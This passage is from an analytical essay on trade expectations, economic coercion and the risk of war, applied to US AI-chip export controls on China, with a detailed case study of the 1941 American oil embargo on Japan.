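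On a favourable reading, a policy that has changed before can change again, so Beijing still has something to gain by waiting. In this example, China's expected access under blanket denial is 10 percent with restraint and 5 percent without it. If there is a 40 percent chance that Washington will reopen sales and raise access to 30 percent, but only if China has shown restraint, expected access becomes 18 percent with restraint and stays at 5 percent without it. The gap grows from 5 points to 13. If Washington might reopen sales regardless of China's conduct, the figures are 18 and 15 percent. Expected access is higher than under blanket denial, but the gap shrinks to 3 points, so Beijing has less reason to show restraint.

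Schelling accepted that a state may deliberately keep an enemy guessing, to leave its defences less prepared or to make it more anxious. With chips those aims conflict, because an anxious buyer can prepare by stockpiling and paying for substitutes. Reversing a policy preserves leverage only if the target can tell which of its actions led to the reversal. Sales of the H200 reopened after a summit and a trade truce in which China had suspended its own rare earth controls. A planner in Beijing could reasonably conclude that pressure on Washington, rather than restraint, increases access.

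## Two theories of how expected supply changes behaviour

Two theories differ on what a rival does once it has judged how reliable its supplier is. Dale Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, argued that a dependent state stays peaceful while it expects trade to continue and may turn to force when it expects trade to end. A group of economists has since argued that a state that fears exploitation by a supplier builds substitutes in advance. If China expects to lose American chips, it should become more dangerous according to Copeland and more self-sufficient according to the economists. Both could be right, because the choice between building and fighting depends partly on how good a substitute the state can make.

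### Trade expectations theory

Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, wanted to settle a dispute between liberals and realists in international relations. Liberals, such as Norman Angell before the First World War and Richard Rosecrance in the 1980s, hold that trade makes peace more profitable than war, so the most dependent state has the most to lose by fighting. Realists, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, hold that a state can never be sure of getting the vital goods it imports, so it has a reason to seize control of them.

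Neither view fits the two world wars. The European powers had traded heavily with one another for thirty years before they went to war in 1914. Germany and Japan relied on foreign suppliers more in the 1920s than in the late 1930s, yet they sought war only in the later period. Copeland argues that leaders cared less about the level of trade than about how they expected it to change.

He starts with a measure of dependence. Suppose a country could produce 100 units a year with no trade and 110 with open trade. To reach 110, it has to specialise by giving up some industries and designing its factories around imported oil or components. If its partner then stops selling, output falls to 85 because the factories were designed for imports the country can no longer get. The country's dependence is the full drop from 110 to 85, or 25 units. Liberals count only the 10 units gained from trade, while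 realists focus on the 15 units lost relative to never having traded.

Expectations determine whether the gain from trade outweighs the possible loss from a cut-off. If *c* is the chance that the partner will end the trade, then trading is worth 10 × (1 − *c*) − 15 × *c*, or 10 − 25*c*, compared with never having traded. When *c* is 0.1, the country expects to gain 7.5, and when *c* is 0.8, it expects to lose 10. The value is negative whenever *c* is above 0.4, so the country can expect to lose from trading even when the chance of a cut-off is below one half.

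Copeland assumes that the leaders of great powers care above all about long-term security, which depends on their economic strength relative to their rivals. Leaders who are pessimistic about trade therefore expect to lose power. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, a set of reviews of Copeland's 2015 book with his reply, Patrick Shea objected that a country that lost its trade could reverse its specialisation and climb back from 85 to 100. Copeland answered that it would lose ground in the meantime. If it takes five years to get back to 100 while its rivals grow to 115, 120 and 130, it has recovered in absolute terms but is weaker than they are.

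Leaders then compare this outlook with what they could expect from war. If peace without trade is worth −10 and war is worth −5, war is the better option even though it is also a loss. Copeland expects great powers to try to negotiate their access back first, because they know that hard policies provoke hard replies. They move towards war when they conclude that the other side will not relent. He reads Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 this way. Expectations can also improve while trade is still low, and he credits the prospect of more American trade with making the Soviet Union more cooperative in the early 1970s.

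Copeland traces much of this pessimism to the less dependent state, including its domestic politics, because that state decides whether trade continues. If he is right, the chip bills pending in Congress could harden Chinese policy before they stop any shipments.

In a 2024 book, Copeland extended the argument to cover where trade takes place. According to *A World Safe for Commerce*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he distinguishes trade within a great power's own sphere, trade with neutral states, and trade inside a rival's sphere. Great powers keep reaching outward to secure supplies and alarm one another by doing so, which he calls the trade-security dilemma. In this scheme, China buys its best AI chips inside a rival's sphere.

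### Objections to Copeland

Some critics think Copeland exaggerates how much he differs from the liberals. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, points out that nobody refrains from war to protect past trade, so the liberal argument about the cost of lost trade was always about the future. This affects who deserves credit for the idea but matters little for chip export controls.

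Gartzke's other objections matter more. Trade may fall because governments already expect to fight, so pessimism about supply may result from hostility rather than cause it. Washington had this kind of reason for trying to keep Western merchants from trading with the Soviet Union. If beliefs decide whether trade brings peace or war, the theory must also explain where those beliefs come from, and Gartzke thinks Copeland's book does too little of this. He adds that major wars are so expensive that losing a partner's trade rarely affects whether a state chooses to fight. By his count, fewer than 4 percent of pairs of states since the Second World War traded enough for the loss to do so. The price of AI chips would be small beside the cost of a war between great powers, so the chips would have to matter for the military and economic power they make possible.

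Copeland's evidence also has a gap. He examined 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and reported support for his theory in nearly nine out of ten. In the roundtable that McAllister and colleagues published, Benjamin Fordham objects that every period either contained a crisis or led up to one. This leaves out calm relationships, such as that between the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895 and 1896. The cases can therefore show that leaders who went to war feared for their trade, but not how often leaders had the same fears and did nothing drastic. Richard Maass, another reviewer, notes that most of the conflicts arose when two powers competed to dominate a region that both thought vital to their growth, and that few began because one power cut off its own trade with the other.

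### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War destroys wealth, so even a state that expects to decline should be able to find a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, calls a 1995 article by James Fearon the classic statement of this bargaining theory of war. A state that fears growing weaker can still start a preventive war, even when both sides see the situation clearly, because the state that is growing stronger cannot commit to honouring today's bargain.

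Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for ten years, and one of them expects to decline. If it goes to war now, it has an even chance of winning, and the war would do 10 a year in damage to each side, so fighting is worth 40 a year to it, or 400 in all. After the first year, its chance of winning drops to 30 percent and fighting is worth only 20 a year, so its rival has no reason to concede more than about 20 a year from then on. Even if the rival gave up everything in the first year, the declining state would collect only 100 + (9 × 20) = 280, so it does better by fighting at once. Both states would prefer an equal split for ten years, which would give each of them 500, but the rival would have no reason to keep to it after the first year.

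A chip embargo could produce this kind of shift if Chinese leaders expected it to leave their armed forces much weaker. If they expected only slower growth in some industries, they would lose less bargaining power, and a concession might be enough to offset the loss.

*Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) adds trade to this reasoning. In its model, two states trade with each other and bargain repeatedly over a disputed policy. Losing the trade would impose adjustment costs, and the state that would suffer more has to accept worse terms. In each period there is some chance that dependence will jump to a higher level. While dependence is stable, the two states stay at peace, however lopsided it is. They may fight if one expects its dependence to rise steeply and soon, because it would then face worse terms in every later dispute. They may also fight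 if outside events threaten to interrupt a valuable trade. In both situations, war has to leave enough of the economic value intact to be worth fighting, so Taiwan's fragile chip factories would be a poor prize.

Either state in the model can stop trading, and a state that foresees dangerous dependence has a reason to do so. Benson and colleagues therefore expect wars over dependence to be rare. They argue that cutting off trade can keep the peace by removing one side's leverage over the other, whereas Copeland argues that it makes states pessimistic about future trade and so can lead to war.

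Timing explains some of this disagreement. In Copeland's figures, a country that stops trading before it specialises stays at 100, while one that loses its trade after specialising falls to 85. Chinese AI companies had already written much of their software for Nvidia's chips by October 2022, so the controls left them closer to the second case.

### How the fear of coercion leads states to insulate themselves

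*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) studies a less drastic way out of dependence than war. It models a dominant state, the hegemon, and many other states whose firms can buy from it. Governments first tax, subsidise or restrict what their own firms buy. Then, before production begins, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it demand for money, a change in the firm's purchases or a political concession, and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.

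A firm complies with the hegemon's demands if doing so leaves it at least as well off as losing the hegemon's goods would. The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with those goods and what it would earn without them. In Copeland's figures for a whole country, this gap is 25 units, because the country has 110 with trade and 85 if it loses that trade. Copeland calls this gap dependence. A hegemon that demands all 25 units leaves the country with 85, less than the 100 it would have had if it had never specialised.

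A government that expects this has little reason to care about its output with trade (110) and a strong reason to raise its output without trade (85). Suppose it subsidises a domestic supplier and limits imports, so that output with trade falls to 106 but output without trade rises to 95. The country's maximum output falls by 4 units, but it keeps 95 instead of 85 after the hegemon has taken everything it can.

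In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services such as payment systems, each government bans the hegemon's system and relies on its own. The countries all end up poorer than they would be if nobody could coerce them, and the hegemon is left with no power. This happens even without a cut-off. Governments expect threats, and they have to insulate themselves early because a country cannot build a financial system quickly after losing access to one.

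The case for government action depends on spillovers between firms. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it, but a bank choosing a system doesn't consider the benefit to the others. Clayton and colleagues find that without such effects, or comparable effects through prices, a government's best response to coercion is to do nothing. Chips probably have strong spillovers. Each developer who writes software for Huawei's chips makes them more useful to the next developer, which gives Chinese officials a reason to push companies towards those chips that no single company has.

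The hegemon can gain by limiting its own demands. If it could bind itself to take no more than 5 units, the country would trade, produce 110 and keep 105, and the hegemon would collect 5 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this in which the hegemon commits to a small, fixed share of what a firm earns when it complies. Governments then still tax the hegemon's services but no longer ban them. On this reading, a dominant state supports bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly because their rules reassure its customers. They also suggest that Washington and Beijing have become less committed to such rules, and that other countries are protecting themselves in response.

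Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, had similarly concluded that an embargo works best for a country with a reputation for not using embargoes. Buyers find more substitutes the longer they have to look, and they do better still if they anticipate the embargo. Smith thought the United States had imposed embargoes often and ineffectively, which gave it a reputation for using them and little benefit from them.

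### Why power rises steeply near full control

A supplier's power does not rise in proportion to its market share. Clayton and colleagues measure how much more expensive a basket of foreign inputs becomes when the hegemon withholds its part. If the hegemon controls a share *ω* of the basket, the price rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − *ω*))<sup>1 ÷ (*σ* − 1)</sup>.

The number *σ* measures how easily buyers can switch from one foreign supplier to another. The economists use 6 for goods and most services and 1.78 for finance.

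| Share of foreign supply that the hegemon controls | Price multiplier when switching is easy (*σ* = 6) | Price multiplier when switching is hard (*σ* = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 80 percent | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 90 percent | 1.6 | 19 |
| 95 percent | 1.8 | 47 |

When switching suppliers is hard, raising a hegemon's share of a country's foreign supply from 80 to 90 percent more than doubles the price increase it can inflict. The United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that a country buys, which helps to explain why they use financial sanctions so often. A small rival provider could weaken those sanctions considerably, because a drop from 90 to 80 percent would cut the possible price increase by more than half.

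Advanced AI chips may be a similar case, since nearly all of them involve American designs and tools and buyers cannot easily change platforms. If so, Washington's leverage over chips is very large but easy to lose. China could escape much of the pressure without matching Nvidia's output if it had a second supplier good enough and large enough to keep its most important users going. That would still be hard to achieve, because the economists' argument about small alternatives concerns small and medium-sized economies, and a supplier with 10 percent of the market could not meet the needs of a country as large as China.

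### One rival instead of many

The model's account of a single buyer and its supplier applies to Beijing and Washington. China gains by improving what its firms could do without American chips, and it gains more by starting early. The argument about worldwide fragmentation applies less well, because it describes many governments leaving a shared system, each making the system less useful to those that remain. One rival's departure cannot set off that whole process.

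Clayton and colleagues also assume that only one state can make threats, and in their estimates they treat target countries as too small to affect world prices. China is large, and its rare earth controls in 2025 showed that it can make threats of its own. The same estimates show China with considerable power over other countries, nearly all of it from manufacturing. The paper does not model competition between several hegemons or the time it takes to build a substitute, leaving both to later research. Both omissions matter for chips, because China can answer an American threat with one of its own and cannot build a competitive chip industry by next year.

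The hegemon in the model also wants its customers to become more dependent. It may sell cheaply abroad to discourage foreign competitors, which is how the economists interpret some of China's own manufacturing subsidies. American policy since 2022 has mostly done the opposite, since withholding the best chips gives Chinese competitors a protected market. Trump's sales of older chips are closer to the hegemon's best policy in the model, although the 25 percent charge makes them less attractive. In the general version of the model, a hegemon can also dislike some foreign activity, such as military research, and use its power to shrink it, which is closer to denial.

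Frieden, commenting on a companion article by the same economists, thinks that models of this kind need more domestic politics. A threat changes a government's behaviour only if it affects the groups whose support that government depends on. Chip controls could easily have the wrong political effect, by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers and a stronger claim on state money. Frieden also warns that states under pressure can invent substitutes, citing Nazi Germany's development of polyurethane to replace rubber.

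### When a pessimist builds and when it fights

Copeland's state chooses mainly between trade and force, and the states in the economists' model choose between trade and substitutes. A real government can do any of these. An invented example puts all three options together, with *p* as the chance that the supplier cuts off the rival:

- Continuing to depend on foreign supply is worth 100 − 80*p*. It is the best arrangement while it lasts, and a cut-off would destroy most of its value.
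- Building a substitute is worth 75 − 30*p*. It costs 25 even if supply never stops, but a cut-off then does much less damage.
- Using force is worth 40, after allowing for its costs and risks.

Building is worth more than depending when *p* is above 0.5, because 75 − 30*p* is then greater than 100 − 80*p*. The rival never fights, because building is still worth 45 when a cut-off is certain. Without the substitute, the rival has to choose between depending and fighting, and it fights when *p* is above 0.75. With a weak substitute, worth 75 − 40*p*, it builds when *p* is between 0.625 and 0.875 and fights when *p* is above 0.875.

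| Chance of a cut-off | Good substitute | Weak substitute | No substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Depend (84) | Depend (84) | Depend (84) |
| 0.6 | Build (57) | Depend (52) | Depend (52) |
| 0.8 | Build (51) | Build (43) | Use force (40) |
| 0.95 | Build (46.5) | Use force (40) | Use force (40) |

A rival that expects a cut-off with 95 percent probability builds its own chips if it can make good ones and uses force if it can't. Pessimism about supply leads it to stop depending on imports, but its choice between building and force depends on how good its own chips would be. This complicates the case for controls on chipmaking tools, which are meant to make Chinese chips worse but also make building them less attractive compared with force.

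The value of war to the rival matters just as much. If war were worth less than 20, the rival would not fight even if it had no substitute and was certain to be cut off. If war were worth 50, it would fight when *p* was above about 0.83, even with the good substitute. Military deterrence that makes an attack look hopeless can therefore prevent the dangerous outcome without a change in chip policy.

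A substitute can also reduce the losses from going to war, which the example so far leaves out. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make trade not war?*, found that two countries that trade more with each other are less likely to let a dispute escalate into war, but that openness to trade with many countries raises the risk because it leaves a country less dependent on any one partner. Domestic chips could similarly reduce what China would lose by attacking. Suppose a good substitute raised the value of force from 40 to 48. Force would then again be the better choice when *p* was above 0.9. China's progress in making its own chips probably reduces the motive for a desperate war while weakening one of the restraints on a war it wants for other reasons.

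### The time horizon

The example treats the substitute as available from the start, but China needs years to build one, and AI may change the balance of power before the substitute is ready. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from an American law and economics institute, treats this timing as central to the dispute. It contrasts the views of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business. Early in 2025, Amodei expected extremely capable AI by 2026 or 2027 and favoured strict controls. Thompson doubted that controls would work in the long term, because China would develop its own industry and American companies would lose sales in the meantime.

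A model has large economic or military effects only when many copies of it run at once, which takes a great many chips. The case for denial therefore does not require that China be unable to train or copy a good model, because China could have the model and still lack the chips to use it widely.

Suppose that China would make adequate chips of its own in twelve years if American sales continued, and in seven if Washington banned them, because the ban would make it try harder. If AI becomes decisive in year four, the ban leaves China without enough foreign or domestic chips. If AI becomes decisive in year nine, the ban has backfired, because China already has its own chips. Under continued sales it would still depend on American ones, and Washington could have stopped supplying new ones as the critical moment approached. After year twelve, the two policies have much the same result, because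 China makes adequate chips under either.

A planner who sees a 60 percent chance that a country will gain a decisive advantage from AI in the first seven years, and a 20 percent chance that this will happen in the next five, should favour denial unless backfiring would do more than three times as much harm as success would do good. AI has advanced quickly since ICLE published its brief, which strengthens the case for denial. But an AI system can be very capable well before any country gains a decisive advantage from it, and the argument depends on when that advantage arrives.

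Thompson proposed selling China the chips while tightening controls on the tools for making them. This would lengthen the twelve years without giving Chinese companies as urgent a reason to switch. The proposal also depends on China's expectations, because Beijing might read the tool controls as a sign that chip sales would eventually end, and start building its own supply anyway.

The same dates affect the rival's choice between building and fighting. If Chinese leaders thought that AI would be decisive in year four, a substitute due in year seven would be worth little to them, and they would be in nearly the same position as a rival with no substitute. Denial is therefore most likely to provoke force under the same conditions in which it works best. If they expected AI's importance to grow more slowly, they would have time to build. An American official who justifies the controls by saying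 that the next two or three years will decide everything may be giving Beijing a reason to use force rather than wait for a substitute.

### What each theory predicts

The table compares the two theories in cases where current and expected supply differ. It also includes the simpler view that states respond only to what they can buy now.

| Situation | If only current supply matters | Copeland | Clayton and colleagues |
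|---|---|---|---|
| Sales continue, but a cut-off looks more likely | No change | Policy hardens, at first through diplomacy | Spending on substitutes rises, above all where one supplier controls nearly everything |
| Sales are low, but look likely to recover | The target keeps looking for substitutes | Policy softens | Spending falls if the supplier has credibly limited its demands |
| Sales resume, with no sign that they will last | Spending on substitutes falls | Little softening | Spending on substitutes continues |

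Dates and private records can help separate these explanations. If Copeland is right, leaders who chose force should have talked beforehand about falling behind their rivals, and their policy should have hardened as they lost confidence in future supply. If it hardened only when stocks ran short, present need would be the simpler explanation. If the economists are right, companies and ministries should start paying for substitutes when a supplier makes a threat, before any shortage, and should keep paying after sales resume. Spending that began long before the threats and grew steadily would suggest ordinary industrial policy.

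The three-option example also implies that leaders would consider force most seriously when they expect to lose supply and doubt that they can replace it in time. If that is the main route from chips to war, the danger over Taiwan should fall as Chinese chips improve, even if Beijing considers the United States no more reliable than before. If the danger rises instead, a likelier explanation is that dependence on Taiwan's factories had been discouraging China from attacking.

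## Japan and the American embargo, 1940 to 1941

Writers who argue that a state may go to war because it expects to lose its trade usually cite Japan in 1941. The United States froze Japanese assets in July of that year, oil shipments stopped, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. In the months between, Japanese leaders met repeatedly to discuss how long their fuel would last. Much of the record of these discussions survives, and it leaves little doubt that the expectation of running out of oil helped cause the war. Historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with Japan's war in China, its plans for expansion and the growth of American forces.

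### Partial restrictions

Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. The United States opposed both conquests but sold Japan much of its fuel and metal. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009), a study for the US Army War College, estimates that Japan imported 90 percent of its oil and that 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, which therefore supplied roughly 70 percent of Japan's oil. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

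The Export Control Act of July 1940 allowed President Franklin Roosevelt to ban or license exports he judged vital to national defence. Later that month he restricted high-octane aviation gasoline, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. He stopped exports of all scrap iron in September, and by January 1941 the restrictions covered iron ore, steel, copper and nickel, but exports of ordinary oil continued. According to the Evening Post (1940), a New Zealand newspaper, a spokesman in Tokyo said that the American diplomat Sumner Welles had assured Japan's ambassador that licensing oil and scrap was not an embargo.

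American officials held back on oil because they foresaw that a full embargo might provoke Japan. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* records the State Department's view that such an embargo would tend to push Japan into using force against British or Dutch possessions. The American army and navy did not want trouble in the Pacific while they were unprepared to fight in two oceans.

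Japan used the year to prepare for a loss of foreign supplies. Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*, told other leaders that the government had spent 660 million yen on critical materials since late 1940 and had bought what it could from Germany and the Soviet Union. He had been trying to reduce dependence on foreign supplies since 1937, in preparation for a crisis that he thought would come "sooner or later". But Japan was short of gold, ships and storage space. Its oil talks with the Dutch broke down on 18 June 1941, and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union four days later closed the route for German goods.

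On 2 July an Imperial Conference, a formal meeting of ministers and military chiefs before the emperor, decided to continue expanding southwards. According to *The Fatal Turn*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, the conference resolved that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter Japan. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony, late that month. From there they could threaten Malaya and the Dutch oilfields.

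Roosevelt met the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, on 24 July, and Welles (1941) recorded the conversation in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State*. Roosevelt said he had allowed oil exports to avoid giving Japan a reason to seize the Indies, and that Americans could no longer understand why he did so. If Japan withdrew from Indochina, he would try to persuade the other powers to treat the colony as neutral and to guarantee Japan access to its food and raw materials. Nomura replied that withdrawing would be hard because Japan would lose face. Japan's operation in Indochina was already under way when Roosevelt made the offer, and he promised nothing specific about future American oil.

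### How the freeze became an embargo

On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps. Japan could no longer spend its dollars without American permission. But Roosevelt did not intend to end oil sales. He told a cabinet colleague that the freeze was a noose around Japan's neck, which he would jerk now and then. At the end of July he approved a proposal by Welles to let Japan keep buying lower-grade fuels up to the amounts it had bought in 1935 and 1936, before it invaded the rest of China.

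A Japanese buyer now needed an export licence from the State Department and permission from the Treasury to use frozen dollars. On 1 August Welles recalled the outstanding oil licences, but by 11 August the State Department had issued new ones for some shipments to Japan. *The Treasury Department to the Department of State* (U.S. Treasury Department, 1941) shows that officials planned to refuse money for oil unless the buyer held an export licence. They were also considering whether to release any frozen money while Japan still had other funds in the Americas. The new licences suggest that payment was the main obstacle for Japanese buyers.

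Record attributes the complete stoppage of oil to Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury, who had long wanted tougher sanctions and used the procedure to refuse every Japanese request. After returning from his August meeting with Winston Churchill, Roosevelt learned that no oil was moving, and he let the stoppage stand. Record suggests Roosevelt may have thought a reversal would look like a retreat, or may by then have expected war anyway.

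Historians still argue about who intended the embargo. 안 (2024), in *1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지*, describes two standard accounts, both of which hold that Roosevelt meant some oil to flow. Irvine Anderson attributes the embargo to a bureaucratic tangle, while Jonathan Utley blames Acheson for acting on his own authority. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy dating from just after the First World War.

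Whoever was responsible for the oil not arriving, officials in Tokyo had to judge American policy by the result. Roosevelt's quota could have left Japan with something to lose only if Japan had received the oil. A chip buyer faces a similar problem when the published rule allows sales but officials don't answer the licence applications.

Japanese leaders probably knew that an embargo was possible but did not expect their move into southern Indochina to bring it on. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar study that former Japanese officers prepared for the American occupation authorities, calls the embargo a "complete surprise" to the government and the high command. That is an exaggeration, because on 24 July 1941 the Japanese Foreign Office cabled its embassy in Washington that newspapers were reporting a possible asset freeze or general oil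 embargo.

### How long the oil would last

Japanese planners gave very different answers to this question, because they counted different fuels and made different assumptions about the fighting.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Planning Board, 29 July | Stocks not yet issued to the armed forces, set against the needs of war | 10 days for light oil, 1½ months for heavy oil, 1 to 5 months for aviation gasoline |
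| Admiral Nagano to the emperor, after the freeze | The fleet's oil under war conditions | 1½ years |
| Suzuki, 6 September | Liquid fuel, even with strict civilian rationing | Until June or July 1942 |
| Prime Minister Tojo, 5 November | Petroleum for military use | 2 years |

The shortest estimates of how long Japan's fuel would last come from the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), which omits fuel that the army and navy already held. Record estimates that the total stock would have lasted 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and substantially less if Japan fought a major campaign.

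The most detailed forecast came on 30 October, when Suzuki's Planning Board told a conference of ministers and commanders what it expected to happen if Japan went to war in December and took the southern oilfields within four or five months. *Shift of Emphasis* gives the opening stock, the expected production and the stock left at the end of each year. The consumption the planners assumed can be found by subtraction. All figures are in millions of tons.

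| Year of war | Stock at start | Expected production | Implied use | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Without the expected production, Japan would have had 1.7 million tons of oil left after a year of war, enough for about four more months. Even with that production, the reserve at the end of the second year would have covered only eleven days. This narrow margin also depended on tankers reaching Japan. The planners expected to lose 800,000 to 1,000,000 tons of shipping a year and to replace much of it, but by the end of the second year losses had exceeded construction.

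According to the forecast, delaying the war from December to March would also use up four more months of oil, and demand would exceed supply by the middle of the war's second year. Suzuki said that synthetic fuel plants could not make up a significant part of the shortfall.

### From the forecast to the decision

Speakers cited the oil figures throughout the autumn conferences, usually alongside a comparison of military strength. On 6 September an Imperial Conference agreed to prepare for war by early October and to decide on war if talks with Washington then offered no prospect of success. Nagano (1941), in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, said stocks were falling daily and that by the second half of 1942 American forces would be difficult to oppose. He still urged the government to avoid war if possible, and admitted that Japan had no means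 of conquering the United States or breaking its will to fight.

The main obstacle in the talks was China. *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* lists as a minimum demand that America and Britain not obstruct Japan's settlement of the war there. On 12 October, according to the Japanese archive JACAR, Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda told four colleagues that the talks still had room for agreement, but War Minister Hideki Tojo refused to withdraw Japan's troops from China. Fumimaro Konoe's cabinet fell within days, and Tojo became prime minister.

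The new government reviewed the decision from 23 to 30 October. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941) records that ministers and commanders considered waiting until March. They thought waiting would help Japan diplomatically, because by then Germany would have weakened the Soviet Union and tied down Britain. They decided against it because Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Indies had grown by more than 10 percent in two months, and armies in the Philippines and Malaya were gaining about 4,000 men a month.

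Japanese planners also considered whether Japan could fight only the Dutch, who owned the oil. They concluded that Britain and the United States would defend the Dutch East Indies, and that advancing past American bases in the Philippines would expose Japan's flank. Without these beliefs, the oil forecast might have led Japan to attack the Indies but not Pearl Harbor.

On 5 November 1941, Japan's leaders decided to go to war at the start of December unless diplomacy succeeded first. One of the two offers they prepared, Plan B, asked Washington to supply oil and restore trade to what it was before the freeze, in return for a promise of no armed advance beyond Indochina. Japan could also move its troops from southern to northern Indochina. Tojo warned that if Japan did nothing, it would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years.

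Secretary of State Cordell Hull's reply of 26 November called for Japan to leave China and Indochina. At the final conference, on 1 December, Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, asked whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had held for a decade. The foreign minister said he was not sure but believed it did. Japan's leaders then chose war without knowing everything they would have to give up to restore their oil supply. Hara consented, although he thought a long war would be extremely difficult for a country unable to stockpile much material.

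### What drove the choice

Much of this record fits Copeland's trade expectations theory, which holds that a state dependent on trade becomes dangerous when it expects that trade to end. Japan still had more than a year's supply of oil when it chose war, so its leaders were acting on what they expected to happen. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022) traces the trouble to the 1930s, when Britain, France and the United States closed more of their trade to outsiders. Japan tried to control its neighbours' resources, which made it look more aggressive and gave the Western powers new grounds for restrictions.

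The order of events gives this reading some support. As late as March 1941 the Japanese navy had made only a very rough study of a total war against America and Britain. The army and navy agreed on a broad plan in mid-August, within three weeks of the freeze. Oil supply had already stopped by then, so a shortage of new oil cannot explain why Japan waited until December. Hope that Washington would resume sales faded during the autumn. But the American build-up continued over the same months, which would have given Nagano reason to strike early even if the oil had kept coming.

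The political scientist Scott Sagan places more weight on how the United States made its threat. He reads the embargo as a deterrent threat that failed because it left Japan no way out that its leaders could accept. Record similarly concludes that Japan's leaders could either seize Southeast Asia or give up their empire on the mainland. Japan would receive no American oil whether it attacked the Indies or left them alone, so there was no gap between the two expectations, and an attack would at least give it the Dutch oil fields. The threat had stopped deterring because Washington had already carried it out. Washington was now trying to compel Japan to leave China, which was a much larger demand.

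This explains why a harsher penalty produced a more dangerous response, but what counted as acceptable depended on what the leaders valued. The embargo created the dilemma only for a government determined to keep its conquests. Withdrawal from China would have harmed Japan much less than defeat, and most of the leaders knew that a long war would probably go badly. Toyoda thought a settlement was possible, but Tojo disagreed. Record argues that pride and the fear of economic ruin both drove the choice.

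Other historians think that Japan had already chosen expansion and that the embargo affected only the timing of the war. Hull took this view before the freeze. According to *Discussion With Japan 1941*, he told Congress in January that Japan had been pursuing dominance of the western Pacific "from the start". The historian Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* traces the army's efforts to prepare the economy for war back to the early 1920s. The decision of 2 July is the strongest evidence for this view, since Japan accepted the risk of war three weeks before it lost its oil.

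Japan had accepted a risk of war rather than chosen war, however, as it had hoped to use its position in Indochina to frighten the Dutch into selling oil. Its long search for self-sufficiency does not clearly contradict Copeland either, because officers who feared a blockade in 1925 were already acting on expectations about trade. Gartzke's objection that hostility can cause pessimism about trade does apply here, because Japan's expansion led Washington to restrict supply, which strengthened the argument for further expansion.

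The records best support the view that Japan's aims in China and Southeast Asia came first, and that the oil forecast then led it to move from threatening war to starting one by a deadline. Without the embargo, Japan might still have attacked the Indies later, but its leaders would not have had their most urgent argument for attacking in 1941. They could have regained access to oil if they had been willing to leave China.

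### What a single case can establish

The Japanese records show that leaders in private based their reasoning about war on the supplies they expected to have, which trade data could not show. This evidence still needs careful reading, because Suzuki and Nagano were arguing for a decision and a frightening forecast helped their case. No official record of the conference of 27 November survives, and the main account comes from Tojo's testimony at his postwar trial. The former officers who wrote *Shift of Emphasis* also had a reason to present the embargo as having "virtually forced" Japan to plan for war.

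The larger problem is that people study this embargo because a war followed it, so Fordham's objection to Copeland's choice of cases applies here too. The case shows that losing supplies can lead to war, but not how often it does.

Japan's conduct before and after the oil embargo offers a limited comparison. While Washington restricted some goods but kept selling oil, Japan stockpiled, negotiated with the Dutch and signed an alliance with Germany. It planned seriously for war with America only after the oil stopped. By then, however, other things had also changed, including the failure of the Dutch talks and the German invasion of the Soviet Union, which reduced the danger on Japan's northern border. Few states facing an embargo are, as Japan was, already fighting a large war that uses up fuel and within reach of lightly defended oilfields.

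### Why chips are not oil

In August 2022 Copeland compared China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil. He warned that if Chinese leaders suspected that Washington planned to cut off those chips, they might seize the island at once. He recommended assuring Beijing that it could keep buying chips, though not the most sophisticated machines for making them. Two months later the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of the parallel, because China could still buy most other kinds of chip from Taiwan.

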